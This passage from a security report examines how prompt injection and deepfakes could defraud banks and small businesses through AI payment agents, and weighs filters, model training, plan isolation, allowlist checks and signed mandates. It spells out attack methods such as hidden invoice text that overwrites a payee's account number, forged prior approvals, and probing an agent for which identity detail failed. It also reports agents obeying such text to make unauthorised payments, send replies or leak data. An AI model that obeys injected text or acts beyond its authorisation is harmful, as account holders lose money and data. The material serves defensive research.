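Two studies did test authentication, using voice agents that identify callers before serving them. In *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026), the agent asks for a phone number and the answer to a security question. It can then give balances, make transfers, freeze accounts and request higher credit limits. The study ran the agent on seven models in turn.

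A second language model played the attacker, speaking in a synthetic voice as one of five characters, such as an impatient customer or a supposed insider. It made 50 attempts at each of five goals, with up to ten exchanges per call. For every goal except getting past authentication, the attacker already had valid credentials. Another model judged from the transcripts whether the agent had complied.

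Li and colleagues compared two ways of connecting the agent to customer records. Direct access let the agent read the records itself, while query access only let it send questions to an intermediate program and receive limited results. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models.

| Attacker's goal | Direct access | Query access |
|---|---|---|
| Get past authentication | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
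| Obtain private data | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| Gain extra privileges, such as a higher credit limit | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time | 36.8% to 71.8% | 44.8% to 71.2% |

Li and colleagues give a peak of 20.8% for authentication with direct access in their text, but the highest rate in their main table is 18.0%. The rates also combine results for the simulated bank with those for the simulated IT help desk and logistics company.

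With query access, the agent never sees the correct security answer, so a caller can't talk it into revealing the answer or accepting one that is nearly right. The same design would protect the security questions that Chan and Chan proposed, if a program made the final comparison. Zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6% for any one model. Human attackers were better than synthetic ones at getting past authentication when the agent had direct access.

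Query access did much less to stop an authenticated caller from asking for too much. The success rate for planting false instructions even rose for all five closed models, including from 4.8% to 8.4% for GPT-4o. A bank also needs limits on what the agent may do for a caller who has passed the identity check.

### Refusing the request but giving away the clue

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank's phone line for card services, where a voice agent can freeze, cancel, replace or activate a card. The caller must give the last four digits of the card, a name, and either an address or a phone number, and the agent must reveal nothing until these details match. The researchers ran 100 scenarios three times on each of 11 voice agents, or 3,300 calls, and graded both what the agent said and what it did in the database.

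| What the caller does | Calls the agents handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claims a branch manager's authority to skip the check | 33 |
| Poses as a bank employee and applies pressure | 32 |
| Speaks a prompt injection | 32 |
| Claims to have passed the check already | 29 |
| Probes for which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Fails verification repeatedly | 11 |
| Probes for a name or address | 11 |

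The agents resisted the spoken injection in 97% of calls, and the remaining call produced no result to grade. But they protected confidential information in only a third of the calls where the caller repeatedly failed verification. An agent could refuse to act on the card and still tell the caller which detail was wrong.

That makes guessing much easier. Suppose a thief has the card's last four digits, ten possible names and ten possible addresses. If the agent says only that verification failed, the thief may have to try all 100 combinations. If it says which detail was wrong, the thief can test a new name and a new address each time, and needs at most ten attempts. A limit on failed attempts would help. So would a program that gives the agent only a pass or a fail, so that the agent can't reveal which detail was wrong.

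The bank's procedure required the agents to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 call in 33 correctly.

The 97% figure comes from one injection scenario, which the researchers repeated with different agents. It doesn't show how the agents would handle an attacker who refined the wording after each refusal. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which runs the simulation platform. A single language model graded the calls, with no human grades to check it against.

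### How far do these results apply to identity checks?

Only *Aegis* and *VAmoS Bench* tested authentication, and both identified callers by what they knew, not by their voices. Lee and colleagues tested a related task, judging whether a picture is genuine. The other image and audio results come from general tasks such as answering questions, describing scenes or operating a device. No one appears to have published a test of injected instructions against a multimodal model that inspects identity documents or performs liveness checks.

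The general results could overstate the risk for faces. Many systems crop the picture to the face before comparing it, which would remove writing elsewhere in the frame, and a conventional matcher can still reject a stranger regardless of a language model's output. Document readers have less of this protection because they have to read every word on the card, including any that a forger has added.

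## How can prompt injection and synthetic media be combined in one fraud?

A forged identity card with words added for the model that reads it would combine both attacks in one picture. Fraudsters could also use them as separate steps, in three ways:

- Prompt injection comes first and gets an agent to reveal or change information, which makes a later impersonation more believable.
- Impersonation comes first, and a fake face or voice gives the fraudster an account or a phone line from which text can reach an agent.
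- Each attack gets past a different check on the same payment.

### When one attack prepares the other

Impostors are more convincing if they know things that only the customer or the bank should know, and an AI agent with access to records can supply that information. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents, describes an attack in which typed instructions induced an agent to disclose other users' data while it was retrieving payment credentials. In a similar experiment by Zeng and colleagues, instructions hidden in material that agents fetched made them leak personal data they had seen while doing banking tasks.

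The two leaks need different remedies. A program that gives the agent only the current customer's records would stop it from disclosing anyone else's. The agent could still leak that customer's own data to a stranger, and preventing that requires limits on where it can send information.

Both experiments ended with the leak and did not test whether the information would help an impostor. A thief who learned a customer's recent payments could answer security questions about account activity. Changing what the customer sees could also help. The injection at bunq put a false request in the bank's own app, and a caller who mentioned such a request would sound more like the bank.

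Impersonation is more likely to come first when the fraudster needs an account, for instance to send text in a payment reference. Zeng and colleagues warn that criminals use synthetic media to open "mule" accounts to launder stolen money. Fraudsters could also use these accounts to send text to other customers' banking assistants. The survey also describes LiveBugger, a 2023 test of commercial liveness services, in which leading services often gave more weight to whether the face made the right movement than to where the video came from.

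A fraudster could use a cloned voice to pass an identity check over the phone and reach a voice agent. The fraudster might then be able to plant false instructions or records, as simulated callers with valid credentials sometimes did in the *Aegis* experiments. But the researchers gave the callers those credentials, so they didn't test impersonation and injection together.

Against the joinery firm, opening an account first would be a detour, because anyone can email it an invoice.

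### The £900 invoice, attacked twice

Two articles imagine an invoice that misleads the software paying it. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, published by a payment-security vendor in July 2026, describes an agent that reads an instruction in an invoice's notes field and updates the supplier's bank account. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December commentary from a British security think tank, describes a very small business whose agent settles invoices below £1,000. In both, no person is asked to approve the payment, so the fraudster does not need a cloned voice.

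If the business confirms new payees and changed bank details independently through a separate channel, as Eftsure recommends, the fraudster has to deceive a person as well as the software. Citi's guidance for companies, *AI Deepfake*, also recommends independent verification of urgent payments and new beneficiaries.

Suppose the joinery firm's agent may pay suppliers only at the account numbers on file, and the owner insists on confirming any change by phone. A £900 invoice arrives that looks like the timber merchant's but shows a different account number. By itself, the wrong number should cause a mismatch, but hidden text in the invoice leads the agent to replace the number on file, so the two agree. The comparison with stored details fails because the agent that makes it can also edit those details. A lock on supplier records that only a person can release would have stopped the fraud.

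The change still triggers the owner's phone check. The owner speaks to someone who sounds like the timber merchant and says the business has changed banks. The check fails here because the owner relies on recognising a familiar voice. Ringing the number on an old, paid invoice would have reached the real merchant.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) argues that deepfakes can supply persuasive evidence for a dangerous action, so that the person supervising an agent authorises it. The paper is about power grids and robots and doesn't test the idea on payments, but the owner in this example is in much the same position as that supervisor.

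The bank's login and approval checks, including dynamic linking, work as designed, because the owner logs in and approves the payment. The bank may still warn that the name on the receiving account doesn't match. An owner who has just heard the merchant explain the change might well ignore the warning.

### What the second check is worth

If the agent can edit the supplier's phone number as well as the account number, the owner may follow the rule, dial the number on file, and still reach the fraudster.

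Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software check and the phone check each miss 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

Out of 10,000 fraudulent invoices, 25 would result in payment. But if every attack that gets past the software also corrupts the phone number, and a call to the wrong number never exposes the fraud, the call catches none of the invoices the software missed. The combined miss rate returns to 5%, or 500 payments.

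Real systems may fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of attacks beating the software that also corrupt the contact record. The combined miss rate is then:

0.05 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.05]

| Share that also corrupts the contact record | Attacks missed by both checks | Payments per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 25 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.49% | 49 |
| Half | 2.63% | 263 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

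Corrupting the record in just 1 case in 20 almost doubles the losses. If the record is corrupted in half of cases, halving the phone check's ordinary miss rate from 5% to 2.5% would reduce the number of fraudulent payments only from 263 to 256. Keeping the phone number where the agent can't change it would reduce the number to 25.

The checks can also depend on each other in ways that don't involve the phone number. If the agent adds a note that the new details look correct, the owner may listen less carefully to the caller. Eftsure advises businesses to keep records outside the agent rather than rely on its account of what it did. It also says a manipulated agent must not be able to approve the instruction it acted on.

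### Has anyone combined them?

No public report appears to document a payment fraud that used both prompt injection and synthetic media. In the nearest case, from about 17 April 2026 until early June, attackers got Meta's AI support assistant to send recovery codes for Instagram accounts to email addresses that didn't belong to the accounts' owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people.

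It's debatable whether this was prompt injection. Meta said in its breach notice that the AI tool had worked as intended, and blamed a bug in separate code that should have compared the new address with the one on file. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the case hardly qualified, because Meta had allowed its support bot to skip through the whole recovery process. If Meta's explanation is right, even a model that nobody could manipulate would have let the attackers in.

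The evidence for synthetic media is weaker. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) says that attackers who triggered extra security "apparently" got past it with deepfake videos made from the targets' Instagram photos. The Decoder attributes that claim to a single security blog, The CyberSec Guru. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site that cites the same blog on other points, doesn't mention deepfakes.

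If the claim is true, the attackers beat two checks in one account recovery, using material from the account to pass the face check. The hackers told their followers that the method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication. Krebs on Security concludes that even a one-time code sent by text message, the weakest form of it that Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. The attackers would not have obtained that code by persuading the assistant or faking a face.

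An older bank fraud had the same structure as the invoice example, except that both deceptions targeted a person. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey, lists a 2020 case in which fraudsters used a clone of a director's voice and forged emails to persuade a bank manager to authorise 17 transfers worth $35 million. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reported criminal charges over the alleged theft of about $129 million through impersonation.

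The next table grades the evidence for each step and for the complete fraud. "Observed" means that it happened outside a test.

| Combination | Prompt injection | Synthetic media | Both in one payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection helps a later impersonation | Demonstrated in a laboratory: agents leaked personal data | Observed: cloned voices deceived people who could approve payments | Argued |
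| Impersonation opens a route for injection | Demonstrated in a laboratory: callers with valid credentials planted false instructions | Demonstrated: journalists' cloned voices passed real banks' checks | Argued |
| Each beats a different check | Demonstrated in a laboratory for payment requests on web pages; argued for changed details on invoices | Observed: a fake video call appeared to confirm a payment at Arup | Argued; the Instagram case is the nearest observed parallel |

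Criminals have little reason to combine the attacks while one is enough. The impersonations at Arup and Fideuram worked without prompt injection, and the Instagram attackers reportedly used deepfakes only when they faced an extra check. As more businesses have a person check an agent's actions, combined attacks should become more useful to criminals.

Some combined frauds may also go unrecognised, because a victim would remember the phone call and might never look for hidden text in the invoice. RUSI cites a 370% increase in British fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler, but that category is too broad to show which methods fraudsters combined.

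### Do the two attacks have one root?

Both attacks may work because a system trusts input without establishing where it came from. Zeng and colleagues see a similar weakness behind both, which they call "semantic trust". If this explanation is right, proof of origin should help against both attacks. Hatami and colleagues favour such proof over relying on detection alone. One example they give is C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a cryptographic record of origin and editing history to a picture or recording.

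Much of what goes wrong in these cases happens because the recipient doesn't know where the input came from. A bank that receives an injected selfie video doesn't know that it came from software instead of a camera. The owner of the joinery firm doesn't know who is on the phone. If the fake invoice had needed the timber merchant's digital signature, it would have failed the check before the agent read it. In the Instagram case, Meta's system didn't verify that the new email address belonged to the account's owner.

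But a genuine invoice from the timber merchant could also contain a harmful instruction. The merchant might be dishonest, a thief might have taken over the merchant's email and invoicing software, or the software might have copied a stranger's text into the notes field. In each case the signature would be valid, and the agent could still follow the instruction.

*Whispers of Wealth* demonstrated a version of this problem with a shopping agent. Instructions in product descriptions influenced how the agent ranked the products. Sellers are expected to write product descriptions, so confirming that the seller wrote one would not have removed the instruction. The manipulation happened before the agent's choice was signed, so a valid signature could end up on a purchase the customer didn't want.

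The mechanisms differ because the checks have different purposes. A face or voice check mainly has to establish who is there, so reliable proof of origin would largely suffice. An invoice agent must also establish what the sender is authorised to change, which proof of the sender's identity doesn't show. The timber merchant is entitled to bill the joinery firm, but not to tell the firm's software to overwrite its records.

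Proof of origin isn't always necessary either. If the agent can only copy the amount and account number into a draft, and a separate program compares them with locked supplier records, an invoice from an unknown sender can do much less damage.

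## Can a model be made to resist, or must payments be checked outside it?

The joinery firm can defend its invoice agent at four points. A filter can remove hostile text before the model reads it, and training can make the model less likely to obey whatever gets through. The software around the model can keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. A separate program can check each payment the model requests before any money moves. Filters and training only lower the odds of a bad payment, while the other two defenses can rule out particular actions if they are built correctly.

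### Filters in front of the model

A filter is usually a small classifier that labels a document, or each sentence in it, as safe or hostile. It takes little compute and works with any model. But as bunq's case showed, hostile text can look ordinary, and an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) measured how much that rewording helps. The tests ran an agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, through two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo has shorter tasks, some in banking, and AgentDyn has longer, more complicated ones. The fixed attacks used standard wording. For the adaptive attacks, a program kept rewriting the text in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The attack figures below are for AgentDojo.

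| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | 56.1% | 49.7% | 62.6% | 36.7% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% | 20.0% |
| New filter by Liu and colleagues | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 36.7% |
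| Progent (limits on tools) | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT (rules plus isolation) | 2.5% | 6.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, so a bank that saw only the results for fixed attacks would badly overrate it.

The new filter did better because it takes the user's request into account. It measures how much each sentence changes a numerical summary of the request and the document together, so a sentence unrelated to the request tends to stand out. Also training it on reworded attacks reduced successful adaptive attacks on AgentDojo to zero, though somewhat fewer tasks were completed. The filter can still only keep or delete whole sentences, so it can't remove an instruction without also deleting an invoice total in the same sentence.

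Adding a second program may also help. VentureBeat reports that Meta combined PromptGuard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which audits the agent, and cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. PromptGuard 2 alone barely helped in the table above, so AlignmentCheck may account for most of the reduction. But the two results can't be compared directly, because the undefended rate was 17.6% in Meta's test and 59.6% in the table.

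No filter can tell whether a plausible claim is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that somebody had already authorised the recipient's AI assistant to reply, and the other only invited a reply. Two versions of the filter PromptGuard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. The test is slightly unfair to a filter because neither email shows whether the authorisation exists. A filter faces the same problem with an invoice that mentions an agreed change of bank details.

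### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Developers also train models to give less weight to instructions in the material they process. The largest public test of this training is a recurring competition that the security company Gray Swan runs in partnership with government institutes and AI developers. NIST, whose AI testing centre took part, values such contests because competitive pressure leads people to invent new attacks instead of replaying old ones.

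*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition round in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacker controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email or web page. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and usually also leave that action out of its reply to the user. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

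Those rates understate the risk to payments, because a stolen transfer is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so in 1% to 3%. The rates also overstate the risk in another way, because contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger emailing the joinery firm would have neither advantage.

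The models in that round date from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds, up to August 2026, that test for harms including unintended financial transactions. The July figures below are for Gray Swan's related benchmark. Anthropic, a competitor of most of the other developers, published them, and Schneier (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

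| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic's later models have held that level. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. The card also says that in coding and computer-use tests run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A bank's support agent needs to refuse dishonest users as well as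 resist instructions planted in text from third parties, and these are separate skills.

Which model best resists injection can depend on who runs the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna was the safest of the three in these tests, though it was the most vulnerable of them in Gray Swan's. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering a wider mix of models, some old or small, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise.

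The software around a model can also undo its training. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested a working agent with real email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts under the researchers' control. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded, depending on which of five models the agent used. Attacks by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, but all 15 attacks through group chats succeeded on every model. The researchers found that the agent's software labelled a stranger's group message as the user's own before passing it to the model, so a model that has learned to put its user first will obey the stranger.

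Training a model to resist injection can also make it handle some attacks worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their emails to Llama 3.3 and to SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to anyone. When the email claimed prior approval, Llama replied 54% of the time and SecAlign 88%. On another set of 4,300 injections, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign warned the user about 55% of them and Llama about 90%.

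Even at 0.2% per attempt, among the best rates in the table, 10,000 hostile invoices would produce about 20 wrong payments. Successful attacks on each model in the competition kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model.

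### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Another approach is to limit the harm a model can do if it obeys instructions in what it reads. In one such design, a planning model receives only the owner's request and writes out the steps: open the invoice, extract the payee and amount, queue a payment. A different model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and can only supply the payee and amount. Ordinary code then carries out the steps.

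If the code is correct, nothing written in the invoice can add a step, such as emailing the firm's ledger to a stranger. But injected text can still change the values used in the existing steps. If the plan takes the account number from the invoice, a system working as designed will process a thief's number as ordinary data.

The guarantee also depends on fixing the plan before reading the data, which many jobs don't allow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that lets no email influence its actions will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

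Progent and DRIFT, the last two rows of the first table, resisted adaptive attacks better than the older filters did. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use, and DRIFT combines rules with isolation of injected text. On AgentDyn's longer tasks, though, the agent completed only 6.7% of its ordinary work with Progent and 18.3% with DRIFT, compared with 46.7% undefended, and it took about three times as long. On the shorter tasks, Progent reduced the work completed by only about four percentage points. Paying invoices is more repetitive than most of AgentDyn's longer tasks, so the joinery firm might see a smaller drop.

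### Must agents always fall for it?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that separating instructions from data misses the harder attacks. They borrow a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it contains and what authorizes it. They ask the same questions about an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer that would make the action appropriate if it were true, for example by claiming that the owner approved the new account number last week.

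Their formal argument is short. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the owner really did approve the change. In the other, a thief invented the approval. Let p be the probability that the agent pays, given what it can see. Because it sees the same thing in both cases, p is the same in both:

chance of paying the thief + chance of refusing the genuine request = p + (1 − p) = 1

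The probabilities of the two errors add up to one however the model is trained, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, an agent that pays only 10% of the time will refuse 90% of genuine changes.

The proof is sound, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when such a pair of situations exists, and the paper states that a trusted source of verification can remove the ambiguity. The proof is not specific to language models, since a human clerk with the same email and no telephone would face the same trade-off between the two errors. It also treats the two errors as a pair without accounting for how common each situation is, which a business would want to know before choosing p.

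The supporting experiment closely fits the theorem's conditions. A model acting as the attacker rewrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with feedback after each failure. The assistant sent a reply its user had not authorised in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, up from 0.67% with the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on three other models, with success rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

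But the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, which told it to act without asking the user whether to send. The assistant also had no record it could check to see what the user had written. The experiment shows how badly a capable model does when it can't verify anything. A payment agent that can look up the supplier's stored account number or ask the owner is in a better position.

Stating limits clearly also helped. In another of their tests, with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

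For payments, the argument therefore applies wherever the firm has no reliable record to consult. Software can check whether an account number matches the one on file or whether the firm has already paid an invoice, but it can check whether the timber arrived only if somebody recorded the delivery.

### A program that checks the payment

An external policy check is a program that sits between the model and the payment tool. When the model requests a transfer, the program compares the recipient, amount and other details with fixed rules, and allows the transfer, refuses it or sends it to a person. It doesn't read the conversation, so text there can't change how it applies the rules. The most important rule is usually an allowlist, which names the only recipients the agent may pay.

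Zhao and colleagues tried such a check together with an input filter on the agent from *LivePI*. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.2% to zero. During ordinary work, the check sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. They had written seven rules for the resources in their test, and much of the ordinary work didn't touch those resources. A business with more to protect should therefore expect more interruptions.

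The most detailed test on payments is Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026). Between March and August 2026, people competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money where it shouldn't. They produced 4,371 attacks over 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke then replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight developers, with and without an external check. Each attack ran once as the attacker's final message alone and once as the full series of messages. Some combinations are missing, but 225,964 runs finished.

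Each attack belonged to one of five policy levels:

| Level | What the policy allows | Attacks | Runs in which the model alone requested a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 709 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Three listed recipients, up to $2,500 | 938 | 3.0% |
| 3 | One listed recipient, up to $500, with a daily cap | 578 | 0.1% |
| 4 | One listed recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 1,293 | 79.4% |
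| 5 | No payments | 853 | 25.3% |

A model that requests a payment hasn't necessarily failed. At Level 4 the agent's instructions told it to make documented payments to the listed recipient, which explains most of the 79.4%. The Level 5 instructions went further, telling the model to use the transfer tool and promising that a guard would intervene. The check blocked every payment at Level 5, but that result doesn't distinguish it from a program that refuses all payments.

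Levels 2 to 4 are the fair test, because the policy at those levels permits some recipients and forbids others. With the model alone, 140 of 76,842 runs sent money to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of 69,297 with the check in place. Among the 68,970 combinations of model, attack and replay method that were run both ways, the count was 105 without the check and none with it.

The check got its zero while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 transfers that models requested, and payments went through in 25,370 of the protected runs. It refused 148 transfers because of the recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for a missing code. All of the requests came from attacks, so the study doesn't show how often the check would obstruct honest customers.

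### How much is the zero worth?

A system can show no failures in a sample and still have a failure rate above zero. If each independent trial has a small probability r of failing, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit on r, with 95% confidence.

The harder question is what to count as a trial. One contestant may send twenty versions of the same idea, and the study replayed each version on up to 14 models, so the 69,297 runs are far from independent. Uchibeke counts the 790 sessions behind them instead:

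3 / 790 ≈ 0.38%

Using individual runs would have given a much more favorable figure of 0.0043%. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had no failures across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. By the same rule, that result is compatible with failures in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

The models also did well without the check, failing in 140 runs, or 0.18%. Those failures came from only 24 of the 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. The fair comparison is therefore by session, with failures in 3.0% of sessions without the check and at most 0.38% with it.

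Most of the failures came from eight sessions in which the attacker's message included a fake record that the bank had already checked and approved the recipient. With full message histories, these sessions led to 111 forbidden payments across seven models. The external check looked up the actual recipient in the policy, so the fake record had no effect on it.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments at these levels. A bank could choose one of those, but Uchibeke argues that a clean record against these attackers doesn't predict one against the next group. That seems right, particularly because the contest offered nothing for beating Level 2, $500 for Level 3 and $1,000 for Level 4, and a criminal attacking a real bank would have more reason to persist.

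A correctly written program that pays only listed recipients can't pay anyone else, however clever the attack, so the absence of successful attacks mainly confirms that this program worked as intended. The 0.38% statistical limit covers unseen attacks of a similar kind, but not a badly written policy, a fault in another company's version, or an agent that can reach the money another way, such as through a browser already logged in to the bank.

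The study covers one transfer tool in a simulated bank, and its contestants typed messages directly to the agent instead of hiding instructions in documents. At Level 4, the program also required a code that the published version of the policy doesn't enforce. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and ran the study alone, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. Others can recount most of the results from the published data and scoring code, but no independent researcher appears to have repeated the experiment.

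The results also suggest that another language model may be an unreliable check. When two models read the transcripts to judge whether a forbidden transfer had happened, one recognised 99.1% of the confirmed cases and the other only 64.4%. Reading the recipient from the tool call is simpler and, in this test, was more reliable.

### What an allowlist cannot see

At Level 4, 809 of the 1,293 attacks, each replayed as a single message, led all 14 models to pay the listed recipient. All of those payments complied with the allowlist. Uchibeke didn't assess whether any of them had a proper reason, and an allowlist can't check that.

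Suppose the timber merchant is on the joinery firm's list, with a limit of £2,000 per payment. The check would still let the agent pay the same £900 invoice twice, pay £1,900 for a £900 order, or pay for timber that never arrived. A dishonest supplier could cause any of these with text in an invoice, and so could a thief who controls the merchant's real account. The firm can add rules that reject duplicate invoice numbers and compare each bill with an order and a delivery note, but each rule needs a record that the agent can't alter.

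The list must also include the account number, not just the name. If the list contains only "timber merchant" and the agent supplies the account number, a thief needs to change only the number.

A corrupted list is worse than a missing one, because the check will approve the thief's account every time and record each payment as compliant. The list therefore needs the same protection as the supplier records in the earlier £900 example, where the agent cannot make edits and any change requires a call-back first. If a fraudster with a cloned voice still persuades an employee to add an account, the agent will pay the next invoice to it, and the external check will allow the payment.

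## What do signed payment mandates protect, and what do they leave open?

The joinery firm's list of permitted payees protects only the firm. Shops and the card company can't see the list, so when the firm's agent places an order, they don't know whether the owner agreed to the purchase. A mandate is a signed record of what a customer allowed a payment agent to buy or pay, and the shop and the payment companies can check it themselves.

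Google announced one system of mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has transferred ownership of the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes authentication standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

AP2 began with card payments. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists bank transfers as future work, so the protocol would not yet cover the £900 transfer to the timber merchant. Suppose instead that the owner wants an agent to buy a workshop planer by card for no more than £400.

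### From three mandates to two

Much of the research on AP2 uses the names from its first version, which had three mandates. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, the user signed an intent mandate setting limits on a purchase, and the merchant supplied a cart mandate listing the items and prices, which both the merchant and the user signed. A payment mandate then authorised payment for that cart. *Whispers of Wealth* attributes the signature on the payment mandate to the user, whereas Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attribute it to the user's digital wallet.

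The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the payment companies. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, much as the old intent mandate did, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase.

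Besides the shopping agent and the merchant, AP2 defines three roles. The credential provider is a wallet that holds the customer's payment methods. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen where the customer reads and approves a mandate, and it must not use a language model. Any company that checks a mandate must do so with ordinary code, even if it uses a language model elsewhere.

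### Buying the planer

If the owner is present to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The agent searches merchants' listings and puts a planer in a cart.
2. The merchant signs a checkout, which is a record of the goods and their prices.
3. The agent chooses one of the owner's payment methods and drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
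4. The trusted surface shows the owner the drafts. The owner approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token. The card network may check it too.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which compares the hash with its current checkout and starts the payment.
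7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the owner doesn't want to wait, the trusted surface can show them open mandates instead, for example for one planer from either of two merchants at up to £400. These mandates include the agent's public key, so another program can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable planer, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the agent's signature and compare the purchase with the owner's limits. A merchant that can't tell whether the purchase is within those limits can ask for the owner's approval.

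| Signed record | Who signs | What it fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Goods and prices | Merchant, against its current version |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Customer or agent's supplier | Acceptable merchants and items | Merchant |
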